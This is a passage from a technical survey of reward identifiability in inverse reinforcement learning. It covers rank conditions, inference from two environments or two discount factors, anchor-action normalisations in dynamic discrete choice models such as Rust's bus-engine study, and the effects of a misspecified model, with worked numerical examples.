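Several later studies found that rewards from adversarial IRL transferred poorly, and attributed this to either the decomposability condition or gaps in the proof. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the framework and attribute the poor transfer to the reinforcement-learning algorithm used inside it. They propose a different rank condition, that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the |S| × |S| matrix of transition probabilities averaged over the expert's choices of action. They show that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition, and conclude that rewards are usually identifiable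 in large environments.

This condition can't be right, because averaging over actions discards the comparison between them, which is the observer's only source of information. It isn't sufficient, because an MDP with a single action that leads to a uniformly random state satisfies it, although the observer can learn nothing about the reward. The condition isn't necessary either. Suppose that the expert can stay at S or leave for X or Y, where she then remains forever. Her choices at S determine all three values up to a constant, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. They recommend PPO, which learns only from its current policy's data, for inferring the reward, and SAC, which reuses old data, for training in the new environment. They report much better transfer with this combination.

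Random transitions cause a separate problem for the algorithm, because f contains h at the sampled next state, whereas log π(a|s) depends on the average over possible next states. The two therefore can't match exactly on every transition. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) builds a learned transition model into the shaping term and bounds the errors in reward and performance caused by errors in the model. This brings the algorithm closer to the equation that the softmax expert satisfies, but whether that equation has one solution still depends on the rank condition.

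### Where the reward ignores the action

The assumption is most natural when the expert wants to be in a certain place or keep something in a certain condition, for example to reach a charging dock, find the way out of a maze or hold a room at 20 degrees. It doesn't matter much whether she earns the reward for being in a state or for arriving there. An arrival reward of 1 at the dock produces the same behaviour as a state reward of 1/γ, because the state reward is received one step later and so is discounted by an extra factor of γ.

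A reward that includes effort, fuel costs or treatment costs violates the assumption, because these depend on what the expert does. Suppose she likes A and B equally but moving lowers her reward by 1. She then stays 73 per cent of the time in each state. A state-only reward requires the two chances of staying to add up to 1, so the test rejects the assumption. Least squares still correctly gives v(A) = v(B), and the general formula for the reward then shows that moving lowers it by 1. This works because the penalty for moving is the same in both states. If only leaving A were penalised, least squares would overstate v(A) − v(B) by 0.56.

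The test can't detect the mistake when there are no spare comparisons. Suppose a patient can accept or refuse treatment when she is ill, treatment always cures her for good, and she has nothing to decide once she is well. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the discomfort of treatment reduces her reward by 5 and she accepts it half of the time. An observer who assumes a state-only reward has one equation for one unknown, so he gets a perfect fit and concludes that being well is worth no more to her in the long run than being ill. It is actually worth 5.6 more, which after discounting is just enough to offset the discomfort. If a painless treatment became available, the observer would expect her to accept it half of the time, but she would accept it 69 per cent of the time.

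Redefining the states so that the reward depends only on the state does not remove the ambiguity, which reappears in the rank condition. For example, a driver's reward depends on which road she takes from a junction, but if the states are one-way stretches of road instead of junctions, it depends only on the state. The stretches that leave the same junction are linked to one another, but not to those that leave other junctions, so one number per junction remains free. The observer therefore needs a real reason to believe that actions do not affect the reward, or at least that their effect is small compared with the differences in value between the places they lead to.

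## One reward observed in two environments or under two discount factors

Observing an expert again under a different transition law or discount factor, with the same reward, can remove the ambiguity, even if the reward depends on the action and the horizon is infinite. Each policy alone determines the reward only up to one free number per state. If the two environments differ in the right way, only one reward, up to a constant, is consistent with both policies. The policies can also come from two people with the same reward and the same λ.

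For example, the flat reward and the one built from v = (1, 0) led to the same choices while both actions worked, but to different choices after the "move" action broke. An observer who sees the policies from before and after the break can therefore tell the two rewards apart.

### Solving for two value functions

Number the environments 1 and 2, and write E₁ and E₂ for averages over the next state in each. The general formula for the reward holds in both:

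r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')]

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

Subtract the second from the first, and the unknown reward cancels:

λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s) = v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

The observer knows the left-hand side, so these are |S||A| linear equations in the 2|S| unknown values. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

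w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')] for every s and a

Constant functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy this equation whenever w₂ = w₁(1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂), because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change either policy. Cao and colleagues call the two MDPs value-distinguishing if at least one of w₁ and w₂ is constant in every solution. The other must then be constant too, so the equations determine v₁ up to a constant, and the formula gives the reward. They prove that, for a value-distinguishing pair, at most one reward explains both policies, up to a constant.

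The definition is hard to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues turned it into a rank test. The test puts the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns, and the pair is value-distinguishing exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. Each additional expert adds |S| columns and raises the required rank by |S|. An implementation should use a pseudo-inverse because the free constant makes the system singular, but the published pseudocode uses an ordinary inverse. The pseudocode also has a sign error in its formula for the reward.

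### Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5

In the two-state example, let the transition law stay the same, with γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.5. For "stay", the condition on w₁ and w₂ is 0.1w₁ = 0.5w₂ at both states, so w₂ = 0.2w₁. For moving from A, it is

w₁(A) − 0.9w₁(B) = w₂(A) − 0.5w₂(B) = 0.2w₁(A) − 0.1w₁(B)

This simplifies to w₁(A) = w₁(B). Only constants satisfy the condition, so the two policies determine the reward.

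Suppose that λ = 1 and the expert chooses each action half of the time when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5, she moves from A 60 per cent of the time and stays at B 60 per cent of the time. Let d₁ and d₂ be the value of A minus the value of B when γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 respectively. Her log-odds of moving from A are 0.4 higher in the second case, which gives 0.9d₁ − 0.5d₂ = 0.4. Comparing the equations for staying at A and staying at B gives 0.1d₁ − 0.5d₂ = −0.4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d₁ = 1, so her reward is the one built from v = (1, 0), up to a constant. When γ is lower, she cares less about staying in the more valuable state, so she leaves A more often to collect the extra reward of 0.9.

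If both actions switch state, the two equations for each state have the same coefficients. That leaves two independent equations for four unknowns, so we can choose w₁ freely and solve for w₂. In this case, an extra reward for being at A never affects the expert's choices, whatever her discount factor.

For any single transition law, we can rearrange the condition as

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[γ₁w₁(s') − γ₂w₂(s')]

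The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must have the same average over next states for every action. State-only rewards led to the same requirement, so two different discount factors need the same rank condition. For deterministic transitions, it is again enough to check that all states are linked. But with a second discount factor, the reward can depend on the action. In linear-quadratic control, a second discount factor is always enough.

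In 2021, Cao and colleagues tested recovery from two discount factors on a random MDP with ten states and five actions, fitting the reward numerically from six random starting points. When they used only the exact policy for γ = 0.95, the fitted reward reproduced that policy almost perfectly but was wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the fits consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

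### How different the environments must be

In the two-state example with γ₁ = 0.9, the solution for d₁ is a weighted average of two measured differences, divided by 0.9 − γ₂. If γ₂ is 0.5, errors in the measurements grow by a factor of 2.5. If γ₂ is 0.89, they grow by a factor of 100, and the observer needs about 1,600 times as many observations as when γ₂ is 0.5 to reach the same accuracy. The rank is 3 in both cases, so the rank test doesn't detect this loss of accuracy.

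The singular values do reveal it, as they did for state-only rewards. The ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest limits how much a relative error in the data can grow. This ratio is about 7.5 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and about 360 for 0.9 and 0.89. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true pair is value-distinguishing if every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth and the second smallest singular value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With four actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε.

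*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the difference between environments by principal angles, the angles between subspaces. In each environment, the reward changes that can't be detected from behaviour form a subspace with |S| dimensions. Any two of these subspaces share the constant changes. If the angle between them is otherwise wide, a change that is hidden in one environment shows up clearly in the other, but if it is narrow, some change hidden in the first is nearly hidden in the second as well.

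Here are the angles, leaving out the constants, when the first environment is the two-state example with γ = 0.9:

| Second environment | Angle between hidden changes |
|---|---|
| "Move" is broken, γ = 0.9 | 42° |
| Both actions work, γ = 0.5 | 15° |
| Both actions work, γ = 0.89 | 0.3° |
| "Move" still works, nothing changes | 0° |

Breaking "move" is the most informative change because the expert's choices then depend only on her immediate reward. The paper proves that if two experts act under sufficiently different transition laws, a reward learned from a finite number of demonstrations performs well under any transition law. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to the transition law.

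### Predicting behaviour without the whole reward

Rolland and colleagues prove that in any MDP with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many environments the observer tries, even if the climate differs between them.

But the observer may only want to predict the expert's behaviour in one new environment. Two environments generalise to a third if every reward that explains the experts in the first two gives the optimal policy in the third. Rolland and colleagues show that this holds exactly when adding the third environment to the matrix raises its rank by |S|. Watching an expert there would then tell the observer nothing new about the reward. For instance, when both actions switch state, the observer can't identify the reward but can predict the expert under any other discount factor. He still can't predict what she would do if she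 were able to stay in the same state.

They also show that an expert's behaviour under two discount factors is enough to predict behaviour under any third one in the same environment if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others. This means that taking that action before or after any other gives the same probabilities of where the expert ends up. A "stay" action that works in every state always meets this condition. Without the condition the prediction can fail, as they show with an example that has three states and two actions.

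Their 2022 experiments began with cases where the reward should be identifiable. In 100 random pairs of MDPs with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. They then used a 10 × 10 grid with rewards of −30 for moving right, −20 for down, −10 for left and 0 for up, added to a reward for each cell. Moves failed to go as intended with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. The method recovered the reward up to a constant from this pair of environments and from a single grid with two discount factors.

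Rolland and colleagues next added wind to the grid, which made the reward unidentifiable. Each new expert under a different wind distribution narrowed the set of possible rewards, but experts beyond the fourth did not narrow it further. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it gave the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

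The last environment was a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, identification requires a rank of 799, and two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, gave only 552. The pair nevertheless generalised to a volatility of 0.6. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment made it fully identifiable, including the constant. All of these methods take the experts' exact policies as input, so the results confirm the algebra but leave open how much recorded behaviour an observer would need.

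### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments can also learn from an exactly optimal expert. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies this problem for state-only rewards. It distinguishes ambiguity that another experiment might remove from ambiguity that no experiment can remove, which consists of the reward's scale, an added constant, and the possibility that the reward is constant and the expert's choices are arbitrary. Each experiment adds a set of Ng and Russell's inequalities and so rules out more rewards. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can impose any transition law, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover a non-constant reward up to scale and an added constant.

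An observer who already knows the expert's best and worst states can measure the reward of any other state s by changing only the transitions. He offers the expert a choice between staying in s forever and a lottery that puts her in the best state forever with probability p, and otherwise in the worst. The p at which she switches to the lottery is the reward of s on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each choice shows whether the p offered is above or below this value, so the observer can halve the remaining range every time.

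*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) adds a known task reward to the expert's unknown reward. In each state, the expert can either stay forever or move to a reference state and stay there. She stays where she is if the total reward is higher there than in the reference state, so the observer can use bisection on all states at once to find the task reward at which she switches in each. If her rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the reference state has reward 0, seven demonstrations determine every state's reward to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. Because the task reward has known units, the method also recovers the scale of her reward and leaves only an additive constant undetermined.

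Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the learner does not choose. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates an optimal one only if the proposal is worse than optimal by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and plans for the one at its centre. Every correction rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. With d unknown rewards, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. It may not identify the reward, since the same task might come up every time, but in that case it soon stops making mistakes.

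Most experimenters have to choose from a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh show that always choosing the environment expected to give the most information next is within logarithmic factors of the best strategy. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the available transition laws to get a reliable estimate, then choose the ones that most reduce their uncertainty. Their bound on the number of demonstrations covers transfer to any transition law, and its rate doesn't depend on how many laws are available. In their experiments, their method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

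The choice of environment can matter even when the reward is learned in only one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same reward features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first because the second grid leaves too much ambiguity about the reward.

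### When the observer has the model wrong

All of the two-environment results for softmax experts assume that the observer knows both discount factors, both transition laws and the rule that turns rewards into choices, which is the main objection to relying on them. Suppose that in the two-state example the observer thinks the second discount factor is 0.7 when it is really 0.5. The equations still have an exact solution, but now d₁ = 2, and he infers that the expert gets 1.8 more for leaving A than for staying, twice the true figure. If "move" then broke, he would expect her to choose it at A 86 per cent of the time instead of 71 per cent. The closer the two discount factors are, the smaller the mistake needed to double the inferred figure. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, mistaking 0.8 for 0.85 is enough.

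*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that nearly all models of behaviour are sensitive to a wrong discount factor or transition law. Its theorem on discount factors covers any model in which potential shaping leaves the data unchanged, such as a softmax expert in one environment. If a reward is shaped with a potential v under one discount factor, then under another the shaping leaves a term equal to the difference between the discount factors times E[v(s')]. Since v can be arbitrarily large, this term can change the optimal policy even if the two factors are very close. A similar argument applies to the transition law when the reward depends on the next state, because behaviour then depends on that reward only through its average over next states.

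Skalse and Abate add the qualification that they count a model as robust only if the learned reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and they presume that small mistakes usually lead to similar policies. They followed this up in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). A value-distinguishing pair also falls outside the theorem on discount factors, because shaping changes at least one of the two policies. The observer can no longer add an arbitrarily large v, so the error is limited, but it can still be large, as the example shows.

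A wrong λ does less harm. If λ is the same in both environments and the observer assumes twice its true value, the inferred reward is twice the true one, up to a constant, and its optimal policies are correct. But if the expert chooses more erratically in one environment than in the other, the observer will mistake the extra randomness for information about her values. Rolland and colleagues prove that their results extend beyond the softmax form to any strongly convex function in place of the entropy term, as long as the observer knows which function it is. They leave open whether this flexibility helps to describe real people.

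### Where to find such pairs

Laboratory experiments are the best source of such data. Amin and Singh suggest running a mouse through several mazes or asking a driver to cross different kinds of terrain. An experimenter who closes a door in a maze knows exactly how the transitions have changed. The experimenter can also lower the effective discount factor by ending each trial with a known probability after every step, provided the animal has learned this probability. The animal's own impatience remains unknown, but economists have studied when it can be inferred from choices.

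Outside the laboratory, Rolland and colleagues propose watching one person adapt as the environment changes, which happens constantly in finance. New rules can supply a pair of environments if they change what an action leads to, for example by making investors hold an asset for longer. Price changes are less useful when they affect only the reward. If a road toll only subtracts a known amount from a softmax driver's reward, every reward that explained her behaviour before the toll gives the same policy after it, so her new policy is predictable from the old one. Her response to the toll may reveal λ, but not the missing values. A price change helps if it alters the transitions, for instance if the state includes how much money she has left.

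It is also hard to guarantee that the reward stays the same. A mouse may be frightened in an unfamiliar maze, and a tax on sugary drinks may come with a campaign that changes how people feel about them. Two people with different discount factors may also want different things. The behaviour in the example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 could also arise if the patient person were indifferent between everything and the impatient one received 0.8 more reward at B than at A, whatever she did. An observer who assumed a shared reward would then fit both policies exactly but infer the wrong reward for both people.

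The equations can detect some changes of preference. For example, if the impatient person had moved 60 per cent of the time from both states, no shared reward would explain the two policies. More actions per state give more such checks. A third environment gives a stronger check, because a reward identified from the first two predicts the expert's whole policy in the third.

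## Choice models with an action whose reward is known

If the observer knows the reward of one action in every state, a single softmax policy in a single environment determines all the other rewards. This holds for any transition law, even when the horizon is infinite and the reward depends on the action. Economists have relied on this idea since the 1980s, usually by setting the reward of a default option, such as not buying, leaving the market or doing nothing, to zero. The weakness of this approach is that the expert's behaviour can never show that the assumed reward is wrong.

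In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, the expert's rewards include private Gumbel shocks instead of an entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust note that when she picks action a, her shock for a is on average −λ log π(a|s), so the actions she rarely takes have especially good shocks when she does take them. Averaged over all her choices, these shocks equal λ times the entropy of her policy. The softmax expert's entropy bonus therefore corresponds to what the decision-maker in the economists' models gains by choosing actions when their shocks are good.

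### From one reward to all of them

Call the action with the known reward the anchor action, a₀, and write g(s) for its reward in state s. The general formula for the reward holds for every action, including this one:

g(s) = λ log π(a₀|s) − γ E₀[v(s')] + v(s)

Here E₀ is the average over the states that a₀ can lead to. The only unknown is v. If P₀ is the table of transition probabilities under a₀, solving for v gives

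v = (I − γP₀)⁻¹ (g − λ log π(a₀|·))

There is exactly one solution because γ is below 1, as with the soft Bellman equation. The difference w between any two solutions must satisfy w = γP₀w, which only w = 0 does. Once the observer has v, the general formula gives the reward of every other action, including the constant that most other classes leave undetermined. Magnac and Thesmar proved the result for dynamic choice models, and Kang proved it for an infinite horizon.

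The solution is what the expert would earn by taking the anchor action forever if she also received −λ log π(a₀|s) each time. This extra amount is large in states where she has better options and so rarely takes the anchor.

In the two-state example, knowing the reward for staying distinguishes the two rewards that no amount of observation could separate. The expert chooses each action half of the time, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. If staying is known to earn −0.593 at A and −0.693 at B, subtracting log 0.5 gives 0.1 and 0. Staying leads back to the same state, so dividing by 1 − γ gives v = (1, 0), and the formula then gives 0.307 for moving from A and −1.593 for moving from B. If staying is known to earn −0.693 in both states, v = (0, 0) and both actions earn −0.693 in both states.

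The observed policy leaves |S| unknowns in the reward, and the anchor action's known rewards supply exactly |S| values, so no constraints remain for testing the model. For any anchor reward g the observer assumes, the formula gives a reward function that fits the policy perfectly.

### Exits and fresh starts

The calculation is even shorter if the anchor action ends the process. There is then no next state to value, and

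v(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a₀|s)

The observer can solve for the rewards in each state separately, without inverting a matrix. Suppose a subscriber can cancel, which has a known reward of 0 and ends the process, or continue, which returns her to the same state. Suppose also that γ = 0.9, λ = 1, and she cancels with probability 0.2. Her value is then −log 0.2 = 1.609, and the reward for continuing is log 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.609 + 1.609 = −0.062. These values satisfy the soft Bellman equation, because continuing has a Q-value of −0.062 + 0.9 × 1.609 = 1.386 = log 4 and cancelling has a Q-value of 0, which gives a value of log(1 + 4) = 1.609. The softmax rule also gives the correct probability of cancelling, 1/5.

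She continues 80 per cent of the time, even though continuing has a lower reward than cancelling, because she can go on choosing only while she subscribes. Her choices bring her an average shock of 0.50 per period, the entropy of a 20–80 split, while the reward for continuing subtracts only 0.05 per period on average.

A renewal action, such as replacing an engine, resets the process instead of ending it. It leads to the same distribution of next states from every state. The average next value after this action is therefore the same number c in every state, and v(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γc. Averaging both sides over the states that follow a reset gives an equation for c, which can again be solved without inverting a matrix.

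Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, use a more general property called finite dependence. Two actions have it if the decision-maker can follow each with further choices that bring her, after a few steps, to the same distribution of states. In the two-state example, staying at A and then moving leads to B, and so does moving first and then staying. We can therefore write v(A) in terms of moving and v(B) in terms of staying. Both expressions contain γv(B), which cancels:

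v(A) − v(B) = r(A, move) − r(B, stay) − λ log π(move|A) + λ log π(stay|B)

Finite dependence removes the distant future from the calculation, so the observer only needs to look a step or two ahead. But it adds no information about the reward, so the observer still needs another source for the two rewards on the right-hand side. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, point out that the observer must still estimate the transition law as well.

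### Rust's bus engines

The standard application is John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher either kept or replaced each bus's engine every month. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine incurs a running cost that rises with mileage, and replacing it incurs a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero.

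Rust's main sample covered 104 buses over about ten years, with some 60 engine replacements. He fixed γ at 0.9999 per month and assumed the running cost was proportional to mileage. In units where λ = 1, he estimated a replacement cost of 9.76 and a monthly running cost that rises by 0.0026 with each mileage band. At 300,000 miles, keeping an engine for another month therefore costs about 1.6 per cent as much as replacing it.

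Replacement is a renewal action and a natural anchor. Kang describes its cost as part of the model's specification, but Rust estimated it. He could do so because a replacement costs the same at every mileage. If g is an unknown constant, the observer can put any number in its place, and all the inferred rewards are then off by the same amount. Setting the mileage-related cost of a new engine to zero removes that error and reveals the replacement cost. The constant also drops out when we compare two mileages x and y:

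v(x) − v(y) = λ log π(replace|y) − λ log π(replace|x)

If Zurcher replaced engines ten times as often at x as at y, a bus at x would be worth log 10 ≈ 2.3 less to him than a bus at y, or a little under a quarter of the cost of replacing an engine.

Sixty replacements are far too few to estimate 90 separate probabilities, let alone their logarithms. Rust avoided this problem by allowing only two unknowns in the reward. His nested fixed-point method tries a pair of values, solves the soft Bellman equation for them, computes the likelihood of the recorded choices, and repeats until it finds the pair that maximizes this likelihood. Each step of the usual solver takes on the order of |S|³ operations, so the method is slow with many states.

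Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, removed the need to solve the decision process repeatedly. They first estimated the policy from how often people chose each action, then used its log-odds to obtain differences in Q. According to Rawat and Rust, if the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, the observer solves K + 1 linear systems once, or a single system if the reward of an anchor is known. However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the reward. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced the resulting error by using the estimated reward to compute a better policy, estimating the reward again from that policy, and repeating these steps. If the iterations converge, they give the same answer as maximising the likelihood of the choices with Rust's method.

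### Neural networks and recorded choices

All of these methods need few enough states to enumerate. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) replaces the tables with neural networks. The method first estimates the policy, for instance with adversarial IRL, whose policy is useful even where its reward is not. It then fits Q(s,a₀) by repeated regression, using only the records in which the expert chose the anchor action. This amounts to solving an MDP with only one action. The log-odds give the other Q-values, and a final regression estimates the average next value, which is subtracted from Q to get the reward.

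Geng and colleagues prove that the recovered reward is exact if the policy and the transition law are exact. When the transitions are unknown, their bound on the average error contains sampling terms that shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of records. It also contains a term 2λε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in log π. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this term is 20ε. Because ε is the largest error, the bound is small only if the estimate of log π is accurate even for actions the expert rarely takes.

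In 2020, Geng and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 simulated steps with a nonlinear reward. It recovered the reward more accurately than classic maximum-entropy IRL, state-only adversarial IRL and a method with a linear reward, even after they adjusted the other estimates so that the anchor earned zero. The comparison favoured their method because the anchor's true reward in the simulation was zero. They warn that the method may fail if the true reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same reward, so setting the anchor's reward to zero would force every reward to be zero.

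Geng and colleagues also applied the method to 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 city pairs to serve, with staying out as the anchor. The five most rewarding markets for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its biggest hub, which makes sense. They then raised the number of non-stop competitors in each market from five to nine. Most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely to. They attribute this to unobserved factors, such as features of a route that attract several airlines but are missing from the data. Knowing the anchor's reward does not correct for variables missing from the state.

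An anchor is also of little use if the expert hardly ever chooses it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the observer can instead know an average reward. Take any weights μ(a|s) that sum to 1 in each state, and suppose that the average of r(s,a) with these weights is a known g(s). Averaging the general formula in the same way gives

v = (I − γP_μ)⁻¹ (g − λ Σ_a μ(a|·) log π(a|·))

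where P_μ is the transition table for someone who chooses actions with probabilities μ. A single anchor is the special case in which one action has all the weight. In the paper's experiments, the resulting method recovered rewards better than Deep PQR and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew. Its error bounds also replace the largest error in log π with weaker measures of error.

In this version, the known reward can be measured rather than assumed. If μ is the expert's own policy, then g(s) is the average reward the expert obtains in state s, which a second dataset may contain. For example, a hospital may have records of how patients in each condition fared, without the treatments they received. If the recorded outcome is what the doctors care about, its average for each condition gives g. The paper tests this on simulated data with 20 actions, where adding the outcome data recovered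 the reward more accurately than anchor-action methods that used the behaviour alone.

Kang and colleagues' method, GLADIUS, fits a Q-function without first estimating the policy separately. It looks for a Q-function that makes the recorded choices likely and satisfies the Bellman equation at the anchor action. That equation contains the average of v over next states, but each record shows only one next state. Squaring the gap in the equation using that one state gives a result that is too large in expectation by γ² times the variance of v(s'), and more data does not remove the excess. GLADIUS therefore trains a second network to predict the average and subtracts the variance term.

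Kang and colleagues show that, if the networks can represent the true functions, the error falls as N^(−1/2) with N records and as T^(−1/4) with T training steps. In their survey, Rawat and Rust report rates of 1/N and 1/T for the same method. If those rates are for squared error, the two sources agree on the rate in N but not on the rate in T. The guarantee covers only states that the expert visits. In simulations of Rust's bus problem and of a version with very many states, GLADIUS did at least as well as existing methods.

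### When the known reward is only a convention

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right. The assumption does not limit which policies the model can fit, so it is harmless if the observer only wants some reward that explains the behaviour. But if the assumed g is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, and the error can't be detected from the fit, which is still perfect.

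Let e(s) be the error in g(s). The inferred value function is then off by w = (I − γP₀)⁻¹e, and the inferred reward of every action is off by

w(s) − γ E[w(s')]

This is potential shaping. If e is the same in every state, every reward shifts by e, and this does little harm, at least when no action ends the process. If e varies, the harm depends on the kind of anchor. For an anchor that neither ends nor resets the process, w can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large as e. In the two-state example, an observer who thinks that staying at A earns −0.693 instead of −0.593 is wrong by only 0.1, but then infers a reward for moving that is wrong by 1 at A and by 0.9 at B.

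The error bounds are tighter for exit and renewal actions. If the anchor ends the process, w equals e, so the error in any reward is at most 1 + γ times the largest error in g. For a renewal action, the same algebra gives a factor of 1 + 2γ. The difference is very large with a discount factor like Rust's, for which 1/(1 − γ) is 10,000.

Errors can plausibly vary between states. A firm that leaves a market can sell its equipment, and will get more for it when the industry is doing well. An airline that stays out of a route can fly the aircraft elsewhere, which is worth more when demand is strong. "Doing nothing" is therefore a safer anchor for a thermostat than for a firm with alternatives. Even a robot that stands still uses its battery, though an engineer could measure this battery use and include it in g.

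An error that is the same everywhere can also matter when the anchor is an exit, because the process ends and the error is not repeated. Suppose the subscriber gets a refund, so cancelling is really worth 1 to her. She still cancels 20 per cent of the time, but the same calculation now gives a value of 2.609, and the reward for continuing is 0.038 instead of −0.062. An observer who sets the exit reward to zero would conclude that she dislikes the service, when she mildly enjoys it.

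### Which predictions survive

Some predictions come out the same whatever the anchor's reward. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), who show that important classes of counterfactuals are robust in this way while others depend on the normalisation. The shaping formula explains the main cases. Here is how often the subscriber would cancel after three changes, according to an observer who thinks that cancelling pays 0 and one who thinks that it pays 1:

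| Change | Cancelling pays 0 | Cancelling pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Continuing pays 0.1 more | 14% | 14% |
| The reward for continuing doubles | 24% | 18% |
| γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 40% | 54% |

Adding a known amount to a reward is safe because the environment is unchanged and the two observers' rewards still differ only by potential shaping. The observers also agree that she gains 0.33 in value from the change. Doubling one action's reward is unsafe because it doubles the error in that reward but not in the others, so the observers' rewards no longer differ only by potential shaping. They even disagree on whether she would cancel more or less often. Doubling every reward at once would be safe. Changing the discount factor or transition law generally isn't safe, because the shaping is harmless only under the original discount factor and transition law.

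By the same reasoning, an observer can rank policies in the original environment without knowing g. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same for every reward that explains the expert, so the observer can simply use log π as the reward.

Rawat and Rust describe a recent application by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which the distinction matters. Readers of serialised fiction choose between reading the next episode and leaving. Leaving has a reward of 0 and leads to a final state with value 0. These two zeros determine the shaping term in adversarial IRL, so the reward for reading can depend on the action and on the text of the chapter. Lee and colleagues use this reward to compare pricing schemes, and find that charging for the most engaging episodes while leaving weaker ones free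 keeps people reading and raises revenue. This prediction does not depend on the zeros if price only subtracts from the reward for reading and the model estimates the size of that effect correctly. Predictions for a scheme that lets readers wait for free access are less secure, because the scheme also changes what waiting leads to.

More precise estimates do not solve these problems. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) derives the formula needed to estimate an expert's value efficiently under a new discount factor, once a normalisation has fixed the reward. The resulting margins of error account for sampling randomness but not for a false normalisation, which moves the prediction by 14 percentage points in the table.

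### Learning the discount factor

An anchor does not determine the discount factor γ, and Magnac and Thesmar showed that behaviour alone cannot. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) adds the assumption that some reward is the same in two situations with different futures. Any difference in behaviour between the two situations must then be due to their different futures, and the size of that difference shows how much the person cares about the future. The paper also assumes that people's beliefs about the transitions are correct.

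Suppose that readers enjoy episodes A and B equally, and that leaving has reward 0. Of the readers who reach the next episode, 10 per cent abandon the one after A and 50 per cent abandon the one after B. With λ = 1, the values of reaching those next episodes are −log 0.1 = 2.303 and −log 0.5 = 0.693, a difference of 1.609. If 20 per cent leave at A and 50 per cent at B, the log-odds of continuing are 1.386 and 0. Since the immediate rewards are equal, γ × 1.609 = 1.386, and γ is 0.86.

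In this example the anchor is an exit, so the values don't depend on γ and the equation for γ has a single solution. With other anchors the values do depend on γ, and Abbring and Daljord prove that the equation can then have more than one solution, but only finitely many. Unlike the anchor assumption, their assumption can be contradicted by the data. If more readers left at A than at B, no discount factor between 0 and 1 would fit, and the observer would have to give up the assumption that readers enjoy the two episodes equally, or another part of the model.

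## Linearly solvable MDPs

An anchor gives the observer the reward of one action in each state. In a linearly solvable MDP, the observer knows the reward of every choice except for a component that depends only on the state. The expert chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and receives a penalty for changing them from what they would be if she did nothing. If the states are suitably connected, her behaviour determines the reward of each state, up to at most a constant, and the observer can calculate these rewards without solving the decision process. The class is limited because few experts can choose next-state probabilities so freely.

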